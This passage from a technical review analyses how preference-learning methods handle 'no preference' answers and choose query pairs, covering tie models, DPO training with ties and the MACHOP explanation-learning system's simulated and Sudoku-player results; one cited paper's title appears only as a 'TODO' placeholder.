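The added term has the opposite sign to d, so the estimate is always too close to zero. The error never exceeds ln C, which is 0.40 for ε = 0.96. The next table gives the utility difference that a Bradley-Terry program would estimate from many answers to one pair under each of the three models, with the models matched to the same tie rate at a gap of 1.

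| True difference | Ties dropped, exponential or Davidson | Ties dropped, Rao-Kupper | Half-wins, exponential | Half-wins, Davidson | Half-wins, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.86 | 2.59 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

For Rao-Kupper users, counting ties as half-wins causes a smaller error than dropping them. For exponential users it causes a larger error, especially when the true difference is small. For example, a true difference of 0.1 is estimated as about 0.01. If the two explanations are exactly equal, half-wins give the correct difference of zero under all three models.

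Liu and colleagues apply their result to data from annotators who had to choose a side. They assume that these annotators flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie, which on average has the same effect as half-wins. But in Rao and Kupper's account, a tie means that the perceived difference is below a threshold. An annotator without a tie button could still pick whichever option seemed slightly better, and the answers would then fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with no bias. The theorem is therefore a good argument against half-wins but a weaker one against forced choices.

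### A Bayesian update with a threshold

Guo and Sanner took a different approach. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the weights and revises it after every answer, including ties. The weights in their setting add to utility. One update goes as follows:

1. Describe the belief about each weight by a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, independent of the other weights.
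2. Work out the distribution of the utility difference d. Its mean is the difference between the items' expected utilities. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the weights on which the items differ, plus a noise variance of 1 for each. Values that both items share cancel out.
3. Keep only the part of this distribution that fits the answer: d above 10 if the user picked the first item, d below −10 if they picked the second, and d between −10 and 10 if they had no preference.
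4. Replace the cut-off distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance.
5. Pass the change in d back to the weights, with larger changes for the weights that were more uncertain.

The fourth step is the approximation borrowed from TrueSkill. Without it, the belief would be a mixture of truncated normal distributions, and the number of components would grow exponentially with the number of queries.

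Suppose two computers differ only in manufacturer, and the program's belief about each manufacturer's weight has mean 50 and standard deviation 20. The possible answers have these effects:

| | First weight, mean and standard deviation | Second weight, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 50 and 20 | 50 and 20 |
| User picks the first | 64.6 and 16.1 | 35.4 and 16.1 |
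| No preference | 50 and 14.4 | 50 and 14.4 |

A tie leaves the means alone here, but it reduces the uncertainty slightly more than a clear choice does. A tie means that the two weights are close together, but independent distributions can't represent that about two unknown weights, so much of the information is lost. An exact update would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between the weights from 28 to 5.9, while the program's update reduces it only to 20.4. Guo and Sanner call independence a strong assumption and accept it because the number of parameters then grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A program with twelve features could easily handle the full set of 78 variances and covariances.

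The method was tested on simulated users who follow the exponential model, with three sets of items: 20 artificial items, 120 real computers and 506 Boston houses. With the best ways of choosing queries, the loss, averaged over 20 trials, fell quickly on all three sets. The weights can therefore lead to good recommendations even when the program uses the wrong response model.

This is reassuring about clear choices, but we learn much less about ties because these users report no preference so rarely that a session of 20 queries may contain few or none. The experiment also covered only one kind of mismatch, in which users report fewer ties than the program predicts. It doesn't show how well the program would work for someone who reports no preference at gaps of 20 or 30.

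### Penalties and cuts

In the max-margin method of Teso and colleagues, after a clear choice, w·Δ, the difference in estimated utility, should be at least as large as the margin. Any shortfall is a penalty called slack. After a tie, the slack must be at least |w·Δ|, so any difference in estimated utility is penalised. The method minimises the sum of all slacks, multiplied by a constant chosen by cross-validation.

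The tie penalty therefore has the same linear form, β|w·Δ|, as in the exponential model. The penalty for a clear choice stays finite when the utilities are equal, whereas the exponential model's becomes infinite. With these two penalties, a solver can treat fitting the weights as a linear problem.

The drawback is that ties can cancel clear choices. The earlier user, for example, has no preference between four and five facts or between five and six, but picks four over six. If each fact has weight f, the two ties have a combined slack of 2f. As long as 2f is below the margin, the clear choice has a slack of the margin minus 2f, so the total slack equals the margin for any such f. The slack penalty for these three answers is therefore no lower at a positive weight than at zero, and the method's separate penalty on large weights favours zero. For the same answers, the exponential likelihood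 with α = β = 1 would give f = 0.44.

A threshold avoids such cancelling because it does not penalize small differences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold to learn how people weigh six outcomes of a transplant system, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. Participants compare two sets of outcomes and can answer "too close to call". Utility is a weighted sum, as with explanations, and the weights add up to 1.

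In its first phase, the program keeps a region of possible weights and cuts it down after each answer. With a margin of error δ, a clear choice implies w·Δ ≥ −δ, which removes the weights that clearly favour the rejected option. A tie implies |w·Δ| ≤ δ, which removes the weights that clearly favour either option and leaves a strip. For explanations A and B, the strip would contain the weights for which 2c − 4f is between −δ and δ. If δ is small, one tie can remove far more of the region than a clear choice can. A tie can also remove the true weights if the user reported no preference between options whose values differ by more than δ.

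Twenty-six people completed the study, answering an average of 39.8 queries each and then ten random validation queries. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the validation answers when "too close to call" meant exactly equal utility, and 80.0% when Zilberstein and colleagues left out the 12 ties. With a tolerance of 0.1 in utility, these figures rose to 91.2% and 93.6%. But a larger tolerance can only raise the score, because it also counts some wrong predictions of clear choices as correct. Judging by the mean and spread of the learned weights, roughly half of all random pairs differ by less than 0.1 in utility, so the higher figures are not strong evidence.

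Ties made up under 5% of the validation answers, far fewer than among the Sudoku players. The noisy simulated users, as the paper describes them, always choose one of the two explanations. The study therefore supports weighted sums and three-answer queries as workable, but it doesn't measure how much the ties contributed to the learned weights.

### Ties in language-model training

The most direct comparisons of ways to handle ties come from language model training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The model's implied utility for a response is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the two responses' utilities.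 The tie terms apply to this difference in the same way for a language model with billions of parameters as for an explanation system with twelve weights.

Three papers from 2024 added ties to DPO. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. When they gave the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, translation quality fell. With Rao-Kupper or Davidson losses, the model translated about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO without ties, and stayed closer to the reference model.

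Training on ties improved the models' calibration by helping them recognise ties, but it did not improve their translations. With the weakest pull towards the reference model, a Rao-Kupper classifier based on ordinary DPO without ties correctly labelled 87% of clear pairs and 33% of tied pairs. After training with the Rao-Kupper loss on both kinds of pair, the figures were 75% and 72%.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also used the Rao-Kupper loss. They varied the share of ties in the UltraFeedback training set by replacing clear pairs with ties, keeping the total at 20,000 pairs. They repeated the comparison on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had judged the responses. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on test pairs.

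| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Rao-Kupper loss |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Ties from human judges improved the Rao-Kupper model, while ties inferred from equal quality scores made it slightly worse. Perhaps human ties carry information that equal scores don't. But the UltraFeedback test set has only 1,500 pairs, so each accuracy there has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and a real difference between the two kinds of tie is far from certain. Including ties made ordinary DPO worse on both data sets, as it did in the translation experiments.

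Liu and colleagues used two language models to identify ties among more than 160,000 pairs of responses, which yielded 847 ties with one model and 3,553 with the other. Training with a Rao-Kupper loss beat ordinary DPO by a wider margin as the share of ties in the training data rose. Because ordinary DPO treated the ties as clear preferences, the margin combines the benefit of using ties with the harm of mislabelling them. A comparison with DPO trained without the ties would have separated these effects.

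By 2026, researchers had begun to infer and construct ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts from data in which every pair has a winner and treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie. The weight given to a tie falls exponentially with the size of the model's own rescaled utility difference, much as in the exponential response model. The method then mixes three losses, one for each possibility, and the tie loss pulls the two utilities together.

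Across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, this method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. But with the smallest model, it won only 42.5% on one conversation benchmark. The average also doesn't separate the effect of ties from that of correcting reversed labels, which the method also does.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, construct ties to stop a model from relying on irrelevant features. They take the preferred response, change only an irrelevant feature, such as the number of emojis, and train on the original and the altered version as a tie. Each version is equally likely to be labeled the winner, so on average a tie counts as half a win for each. The bias that Liu and colleagues found does not arise, because the two versions are meant to be equally good.

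For a weighted sum of features, Moya and colleagues derive how much each tie reduces the reliance on irrelevant features. The reduction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's current utility difference between the two responses. A tie therefore has no effect if the model already rates the responses as equal, and a large effect if it contradicts a strong preference. This suggests selecting the ties with the largest |m|, which takes little computation.

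They tested the rule on a language model with 1 billion parameters. In one task the model recommended hotels, and seven irrelevant fields were positively correlated with quality in the training data but negatively correlated with it in the test data. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected by the rule, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones, and 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a second task, with emojis as the irrelevant feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers controlled both the irrelevant features and the reversal, so the gains on ordinary preference data may be smaller.

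The tanh(m/2) rule applies directly to explanations if a program counts a tie as half a win for each one, and Davidson's loss behaves similarly. A no-preference answer would then change the weights most when the program had predicted a clear choice. If the program shows pairs it scores as nearly equal, the ties it gets will mostly confirm its estimates. Ignoring those ties would make little difference to the weights, although using them would still make a Bayesian program more certain. Ignoring a tie matters most when the program had scored the two explanations far apart.

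## Choosing which two explanations to show

A program that discards no-preference answers learns nothing from those queries, which is a reason to avoid pairs that are likely to end in a tie. The explanations in these pairs have nearly equal utility, and such pairs would be the most useful to ask about if the user always had to choose one.

### Information per query

Fisher information measures how much an answer helps to pin down an unknown quantity. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, derive it for a single forced choice between two items that each have their own strength. When strength comes from a weighted sum of features and α = 1, the information about the weights is

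p(1 − p) · ΔΔᵀ,

where p is the probability of picking the first explanation and ΔΔᵀ is the table of all products ΔᵢΔⱼ of the feature differences. Larger feature differences therefore give more information. For a feature difference of fixed size, only p(1 − p) varies, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, which means d = 0.

In the exponential model, the user makes a clear choice with probability 1 − exp(−β|d|). If the program discards ties, the factor in front of ΔΔᵀ becomes

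(1 − exp(−β|d|)) · p(1 − p).

This factor is zero at d = 0, because the user always reports no preference there. For α = β = 1 and t = exp(−|d|), p(1 − p) = t/(1 + t)² and the factor is t(1 − t)/(1 + t)². Its derivative with respect to t is (1 − 3t)/(1 + t)³, so the factor is largest at t = 1/3. The best gap is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10, and the factor there is 1/8, half the peak for a forced choice. At this gap the user picks the better explanation half the time, reports no preference a third of the time and picks the worse explanation a sixth of the time.

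The next table compares the factor for a forced choice with the factor when the program discards ties. The last column uses Davidson's model with ν = 1.31, which has the same tie rate as the exponential model at a gap of 1.

| Utility gap | Forced choice | Exponential, ties discarded | Davidson, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.092 | 0.144 |
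| 1.10 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.035 |

So the conflict comes partly from the exponential model. Users who follow the Davidson model often choose even between equally good explanations, so equal pairs are still the best to show them. For users who follow the exponential model with β = 5, the best gap falls to about 0.58, and the peak is 87% as high as with forced choice. How far a program should avoid close pairs depends on how often real people answer "no preference" to them, which nobody has measured for explanations.

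The program also has only an estimate of the true gap. Suppose it scores two explanations as equal, and the error in its estimate of d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The true gap is then usually well above zero, and averaging the factor over the possible gaps gives 0.088, or 70% of the best possible value. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average drops to 0.019. Showing close pairs is therefore reasonable early in a session but a poor choice once the weights are nearly right.

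Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, use a similar idea to choose pairs. They maximise mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the answer before asking, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the user's preferences were known exactly. The first term favours pairs whose outcome the program can't predict, and subtracting the second favours pairs that the user will answer reliably. In their model, people prefer items close to an ideal point, and their judgements get noisier the further the items are from it. The two items in the best pair therefore lie on opposite sides of the estimated ideal point, at a moderate distance from it, in the direction where the estimate is least certain.

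Nadagouda and colleagues model answers as unreliable for very different items as well as for nearly identical ones, which none of the tie models above does. This assumption is plausible for explanations, since two steps that explain different cells by different kinds of reasoning may be hard to compare. But Nadagouda and colleagues motivate it with illustrations, such as shades of blue, and not with measurements of how people answer.

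Using ties instead of discarding them reduces the loss. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates users who sort alternatives into levels, placing two on the same level if their utilities are close. Its learning methods use the average features of each level. At the widest tie threshold, 37% of sessions contained a tie, and one of the ranking scores fell from 0.418 to 0.335. The paper describes the methods as robust to ties, which seems fair, although a drop of about a fifth is not negligible.

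### The Choice Perceptron's pair

Dragone and colleagues proposed the selection rule that Foschini and colleagues use as their baseline. The first explanation, y₁, is the one with the lowest cost under the current weights. The second, y₂, minimises

(1 − γ) · w·φ(y) − γ · D(y, y₁),

where D(y, y₁) is the distance between the two explanations, the sum of the absolute differences between their features. The features of y₂ must differ from those of y₁. At query number t, γ is 1/t. The first query therefore ignores cost and looks for the most distant explanation. At the second query, cost and distance count equally, and by the tenth, cost counts nine times as much.

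Dragone and colleagues designed the rule to tighten their regret bound. The distance term tends to increase the true gain w*·Δ, and the cost term keeps the current scores of the two explanations close. Because the pair always includes the current best explanation, the user is sure to see their favourite once the weights are right.

As γ shrinks, the second explanation tends to become a near-copy of the first. Suppose the current weights are 0.2 per fact and 1.4 per constraint, and the program has three candidates. A has 8 facts and 1 constraint, B has 4 facts and 3 constraints, and the third is A with one redundant fact added. A has the lowest cost, so it comes first.

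| | Cost | Distance from A | Score at query 3 | Score at query 4 | Score at query 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.0 | 6 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 4.45 |
| Padded A | 3.2 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.99 |

The program chooses the candidate with the lower score. At the third query it pairs A with B, but from the fourth query on, if the weights stay the same, it pairs A with the padded copy.

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature. Here A dominates its padded copy because it has fewer facts and the same number of constraints. Every user with positive weights prefers A, so we can't learn from their answer how many facts a constraint is worth to them. Foschini and colleagues observed that the first explanation often dominated the second. Their definition of an explanation step doesn't exclude redundant facts, so padded copies may be one cause.

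A dominated pair can waste a query and also change the learned weights without justification. If the user picks A over the padded copy, the perceptron's update raises the weight of facts by η, although every possible user would have given the same answer. A user who cares little about facts will probably report no preference. With a true weight of 0.25 per fact and β = 1, this happens 78% of the time.

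### The two repairs in MACHOP

Foschini and colleagues call their improved version MACHOP, short for Multi-Armed CHOice Perceptron. The first repair is a constraint on the second explanation:

φ₁(y₂) < φ₁(y₁) or φ₂(y₂) < φ₂(y₁) or … or φₚ(y₂) < φₚ(y₁).

The second explanation must be better than the first on at least one feature. In the example, this excludes the padded copy and allows B, which uses fewer facts. The program doesn't need a constraint requiring the first to be better than the second on some feature. As long as all the weights are positive, an explanation that dominated the first would have a lower cost, so the program would have put it first.

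The constraint still allows very similar pairs, such as two explanations that differ by swapping one nearby fact for a distant one. The second repair therefore multiplies each feature's difference in the distance by a weight uᵢ, so that the program tends to choose pairs that differ on features worth asking about.

The formula for uᵢ comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing their payouts. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each machine's average payout. The bonus is large for machines that the gambler has rarely tried. In MACHOP the features take the place of the machines:

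uᵢ = qᵢ + 2√(ln|Q| / Nᵢ).

|Q| is the number of queries so far, and Nᵢ is the number in which the two explanations differed on feature i. The success rate qᵢ is the share of those Nᵢ queries in which the user picked the explanation with the lower value of the feature. These are the values for two features after 20 queries:

| | Often compared | Rarely compared |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in which the pair differed, Nᵢ | 16 | 4 |
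| Success rate, qᵢ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Weight, uᵢ | 1.62 | 2.23 |

The rarely compared feature gets the higher weight even though its success rate is no better than chance. If candidate A differs from the first explanation by 4 on the well-explored feature and candidate B differs by 3 on the rarely compared one, plain distance would select A. The weighted distances are 6.5 for A and 6.7 for B, so MACHOP chooses B. A feature that has never differed has an infinite weight, so the program tries it next.

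It is unclear how no-preference answers (ties) affect these counts. Foschini and colleagues define qᵢ and Nᵢ by summing over pairs of a chosen and a rejected explanation, and a tie has neither. If the program leaves ties out of Nᵢ, a feature that the user doesn't care about keeps a high bonus, because pairs that test only that feature keep ending in ties. The program would then keep testing the feature that matters least. Counting ties in Nᵢ but not as successes would avoid this, since both the bonus and the success rate would fall.

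Foschini and colleagues tested the repairs in turn with simulated users. The constraint significantly lowered regret in seven of eight set-ups, which combined two kinds of puzzle with four ways of scaling the features. They then kept the constraint and compared three versions of the distance. The upper-confidence weights lowered regret by about 40% relative to the unweighted version on both Sudoku and logic-grid puzzles. The third version, which used the learned preference weights as the uᵢ, helped on Sudoku but not on logic-grid puzzles.

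The averages hide a difference between typical and bad outcomes:

| Distance weights | Sudoku, mean regret | Sudoku, median | Logic-grid, mean regret | Logic-grid, median | Logic-grid, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.51 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 25.7 |
| Upper-confidence weights | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 3.8 |

On logic-grid puzzles, the learned weights have a slightly better median, but the upper-confidence weights do better on average because they prevent a few very bad results. This fits Foschini and colleagues' reason for using upper-confidence weights, which is that learned weights can make the program concentrate too early on features that looked important at first. A feature with a weight near zero would hardly count towards the distance, so the program might never discover a mistake about it.

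The size of each effect is less certain than its direction. Each version had its own learning rate, ranging from 0.5 to 10 among those compared on Sudoku with the constraint, so part of the 40% may come from differences in learning rate. Foschini and colleagues also didn't test the upper-confidence weights without the constraint, so we can't tell from their results whether the weights alone would have avoided most of the dominated pairs.

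### Pools and clusters

To avoid calling a solver during the session, Defresne and colleagues generate 10,000 random solutions before it starts. Their program may relax some of the problem's constraints to do this quickly, as long as a user can still sensibly judge the results. For example, a user can still judge a route that collects too small a prize.

For each query, the program computes the utility of every solution in the pool under each of its 25 weight vectors. A solution's selection score is (1 − γ) times the average of these utilities plus γ times their standard deviation, again with γ = 1/t. Like MACHOP's, this is an upper confidence bound, but it applies to whole solutions instead of features. The standard deviation is not linear, so it would be hard for a solver to handle, but it is easy to compute for each solution in the pool.

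The two solutions with the highest scores tend to be almost the same. For routes, the program therefore first sorts the pool into five clusters with similar features. At each query it picks two clusters at random and shows the highest-scoring solution from each. Leaving out this step had a large effect:

| | With clustering | Without clustering |
|---|---|---|
| No-preference answers | 0.7% | 8.0% |
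| Relative regret | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Satisfied users | 100% | 40% |

Without clustering, 98.3% of the pairs came from a single cluster. Defresne and colleagues introduced clustering because users are likely to be indifferent between similar solutions, but the extra ties can't explain most of the drop in performance without it. They used up only about 7 queries in 100, and with clustering the program needed just 20 queries to bring average regret below 10%. The other 92 answers must have given the program much less information than they should have. This agrees with the information formula, in which even a clear choice provides little information when Δ is small.

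Both parts of the selection score also help reduce regret. On the computer task, where the program doesn't use clusters, regret was 2.2% with the full score, 2.7% with the average utility alone and 8.0% with the standard deviation alone. With the standard deviation alone, the program selects only for uncertainty, so it uses queries on computers that nobody would buy.

Selecting from a pool is much faster than using the Choice Perceptron's solver. For routes with 20 stops, selection took 0.004 seconds per query from the pool and 52 seconds with the solver. With 100 stops, it took 0.05 seconds from the pool, after less than 20 minutes of preparation, while the solver reached its limit of 300 seconds.

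Explanations are harder to put in a pool, because each state of a puzzle has its own set. Relaxing the problem doesn't help much either, because facts and constraints that don't imply the new fact don't explain it. But if the designer fixes the training puzzles and the order of the facts in advance, a solver could generate a few hundred valid explanations for each step overnight. The program could then choose among pairs directly, which Defresne and colleagues suggest as future work. With 200 explanations there are 19,900 pairs, few enough to compute the expected information from each, accounting for ties.

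### Value of information

Guo and Sanner choose queries by their expected effect on the final recommendation. For each possible pair, their program goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the probability of each of the three answers under its current beliefs.
2. Update the beliefs as if the user had given that answer.
3. Find the item that it would now recommend, and the largest expected loss from recommending it when some other item might be better.
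4. Average this loss over the three answers, using their probabilities.

The program asks about the pair with the lowest average. Ties need no special treatment. A pair that is likely to end in a tie scores badly if the tie would leave the possible loss unchanged, but scores better if the tie would settle a doubt about the recommendation.

This method is slow because it requires many updates. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, and choosing one pair took 10.4 seconds on Guo and Sanner's desktop computer. Considering only the pairs that include the current best item cut this to 1.0 second. A simplified version skips the imagined answers and pairs the current best item with the one that has the highest expected loss. It took 2 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for choosing a pair at random.

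Restricting the search to pairs that include the current best item barely worsened the results, because after the second query the full search always picked such a pair. This supports the design of the Choice Perceptron and MACHOP, which always show the current best explanation. The restricted search was also among the best methods on all three of Guo and Sanner's sets of items.

### Recent results on adaptive selection

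*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) gives some further support for asking about the leader. It tests a rule that re-ranks the alternatives after every answer, then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative it has not yet been compared with. Users in this setting state how many times better one alternative is than another. In simulations with 15 alternatives, 30 comparisons and medium noise, the rule found the best alternative in 68.2% of runs, compared with 61.4% for random pairs and 60.6% for a rule designed to estimate all the priorities accurately. An older rule, modified by Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, did slightly better than theirs, at 70.7%.

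Re-ranking after each answer helped most when there were many alternatives and few questions. With 15 alternatives and 8 questions after the initial set, it raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points over keeping the initial order. With 7 alternatives the difference was negligible. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also let the program stop once the probable loss from choosing the leading alternative was small enough, which cut the number of additional questions by 11% to 36%. The explanation systems instead run for a fixed number of queries.

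*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a program that always asks about the current best solution can get stuck in a local optimum, refining a mediocre solution and never finding a better one. This risk is probably smaller for explanations than for a single fixed problem, because the puzzle changes after every query. The current best explanation changes with it, which gives the queries some variety without deliberate exploration.

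Jayasinghe and colleagues found that the best rule for choosing a pair depends on the noise level. At low to moderate noise, asking about the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered rankings best. At the highest noise levels, choosing the comparison most likely to separate the items' estimated strengths gave better rankings. Their simulated judges had to choose a side, so neither rule was tested with ties.

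Active selection doesn't always do better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares the two for training language models by direct preference optimization, with the same number of labels for each, and finds random selection hard to beat. One reason may be that a pretrained model already produces good and varied candidates, so random pairs are informative too. A program that starts with every weight at 1 lacks this advantage, and the differences that Defresne and colleagues and Foschini and colleagues measured are large. But neither study includes a baseline that shows random pairs of reasonable explanations, which would be easy to add.

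### Waiting for the next pair

MACHOP needs two solver calls per query, and each one searches the explanations of every fact still unexplained. Foschini and colleagues tried to shorten the wait by fixing the order of the facts before the session, so that the solver searches only the explanations of one fact. They took the order from the sequence of smallest explanation steps. The table gives the average waiting time per query and the mean relative regret after 100 queries with simulated users.

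| Fact to explain | Sudoku, wait | Sudoku, regret | Logic-grid, wait | Logic-grid, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen during the session | 35.6 s | 0.41 | 49.2 s | 0.95 |
| Fixed in advance | 12.5 s | 0.59 | 8.3 s | 1.36 |

Over 100 queries, a user would wait about an hour for Sudoku and 82 minutes for logic-grid puzzles if the program chose the fact. Fixing the facts in advance cuts the totals to 21 and 14 minutes. It also raises mean regret by about 43% on both kinds of puzzle, although Foschini and colleagues describe the increase as slight. Median regret doubled on Sudoku, from 0.27 to 0.54, but fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on logic-grid puzzles, where a few very bad results pulled up the mean.

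When the fact is fixed, both explanations concern the same cell. This probably makes the question easier to answer, but the user never compares an easy step for one cell with a harder step for another. In testing, the program must still choose the cell as well as the explanation, and this mismatch with training may account for some of the extra regret.

The order of the facts also affects how long a query takes. With a random order, logic-grid queries took 11.2 seconds, but Sudoku queries took 44.2 seconds, longer than when the program searched every cell. At a given point, some cells have only complicated explanations, and the solver takes a long time to find the best of them, while a search over all cells can choose a cell that is easy to explain.

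Waiting times also depend on the user's preferences. Real Sudoku players waited only 1 to 3 seconds for each pair, and Foschini and colleagues attribute the longer waits in simulation to simulated users whose random weights sometimes favour complicated explanations. The averages in the table are therefore too high for Sudoku players, and for them fixing the facts in advance may not be worth the extra regret. For larger problems, a program could compute the next pair for each of the three possible answers while the user compares the current two explanations.

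## Results with simulated and real users

Foschini and colleagues measured the complete MACHOP system's relative regret on simulated users and asked thirty people to choose between its explanations and the smallest ones.

### Simulated users

The simulations used generated Sudoku puzzles and a set of logic-grid puzzles from earlier work. Ten simulated users answered 100 queries in each of five runs per method. The table gives relative regret after training, averaged over the steps of whole puzzles.

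| | Sudoku, mean | Sudoku, worst | Logic-grid, mean | Logic-grid, median | Logic-grid, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron | 2.0 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.88 | 27.4 |
| MACHOP | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 3.8 |

On Sudoku, the Choice Perceptron's explanations scored on average three times as high as the best ones on the user's objective, where lower is better, and MACHOP's scored 1.4 times as high. On logic-grid puzzles, the Choice Perceptron's scored nearly five times as high as the best, and MACHOP's just under twice as high. Foschini and colleagues report that MACHOP reduced regret, the excess over the best score, by 80% on both kinds of puzzle, but their figures for logic-grid puzzles give a 75% reduction.

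On logic-grid puzzles, MACHOP's median was only a third lower than the Choice Perceptron's. Half of the Choice Perceptron's results were at or below 0.88, but its mean was 3.8, so the other half must average at least 6.7. MACHOP's worst result was 3.8, so most of its advantage on these puzzles comes from avoiding very bad outcomes. The variant with learned weights in the distance has a slightly lower median than MACHOP but, like the Choice Perceptron, sometimes fails badly.

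The simulated users' weights help explain such extreme values. Suppose a user's best explanation has a cost of 4, and the program picks one that adds a clue with a true weight of 100. The relative regret for that step is 25. If real preferences are less lopsided, the mean overstates how much MACHOP would help a typical person with logic-grid puzzles.

The upper-confidence weights, which give MACHOP its name, account for about a fifth of the total reduction in regret. Adding them cut regret by about 40%, so the version without them must have had a mean regret of about 0.7 on Sudoku and 1.6 on logic-grid puzzles. The rest of the reduction came from the constraint and perhaps from differences in scaling and learning rate.

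Ten users are also a small sample for such uneven results. The standard deviation of regret on logic-grid puzzles was 7.7 for the Choice Perceptron and 1.0 for MACHOP. The five runs for each user share the same true weights, so they aren't independent. If each user counted only once, the difference in mean regret would be 1.2 standard errors, compared with 2.6 if all 50 runs were independent. The same calculation for Sudoku gives 1.7 and 3.9. The paper doesn't report a user-by-user comparison, which would be more precise.

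### Thirty Sudoku players

Relative regret can be calculated only when the true weights are known, so the study with real people used a different measure. Each of the 30 participants trained both methods on Sudoku, with up to 50 queries. Foschini and colleagues solved a new puzzle in 56 steps, using the smallest explanation at each step. For each step, the program also generated an explanation with the learned weights, and the participant chose between the two or reported no preference. Participants made these comparisons after 10, 30 and 50 training queries. The table gives the average share of each answer and the average time the program took to generate a training query.

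| Method | Training queries | Picked the learned explanation | Picked the smallest | No preference | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACHOP | 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% | 1.4 s |
| MACHOP | 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% | 2.6 s |
| MACHOP | 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 3.0 s |
| Choice Perceptron | 10 | 16.2% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 0.9 s |
| Choice Perceptron | 30 | 44.8% | 33.2% | 22.1% | 1.4 s |
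| Choice Perceptron | 50 | 38.8% | 42.5% | 18.7% | 1.3 s |

After 30 queries, participants who made a clear choice picked MACHOP's explanation about 87% of the time. After 50 queries, they picked it 85% of the time, so the last 20 queries added little. The Choice Perceptron's figure fell from 57% to 48% over those 20 queries.

Foschini and colleagues suggest that the Choice Perceptron overfits because it concentrates too much on explanations it already rates highly. Its performance declined unevenly across participants. Between 30 and 50 queries, the lower quartile for how often participants picked its explanations dropped from 33% to 17%, while the upper quartile barely moved. After 50 queries, one participant never picked the Choice Perceptron's explanation, and another picked it in 51 of the 56 comparisons. MACHOP was more consistent, with participants picking its explanation in 25 to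 52 of the 56 comparisons.

A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared the two methods using the difference between each person's two shares. It gave p < 0.001 after 10 queries and p < 0.000001 after 30 and 50. Cliff's delta was 0.37, 0.62 and 0.71 respectively. This is the chance that a randomly drawn MACHOP share is higher than a randomly drawn Choice Perceptron share, minus the chance that it is lower. After both 30 and 50 queries, no participant picked the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's. That is strong evidence for a sample of 30, although participants never saw the two methods' explanations side by side.

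After 10 queries, participants preferred the smallest explanation twice as often as MACHOP's. Early learning probably made the explanations worse, because if the weights all start at 1, as in the paper's example, the program should begin with explanations close to the smallest ones. A few large updates may have pushed some weights much too far or even below zero. Nobody measured when between 10 and 30 queries the learned explanations became better. To guard against this early decline, a program could keep showing the smallest explanations until its learned weights predict the user's latest answers better than equal weights do, which would require no extra queries.

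Each participant labelled around 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, or one every 7 to 14 seconds, including the wait. About three quarters of these labels came from the evaluation. Without it, training MACHOP with 50 queries would take a user roughly 6 to 11 minutes at this pace, which is quite practical. But a few seconds is little time to study two marked-up grids, and many of the answers probably reflect a first impression.

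### What the Sudoku study leaves open

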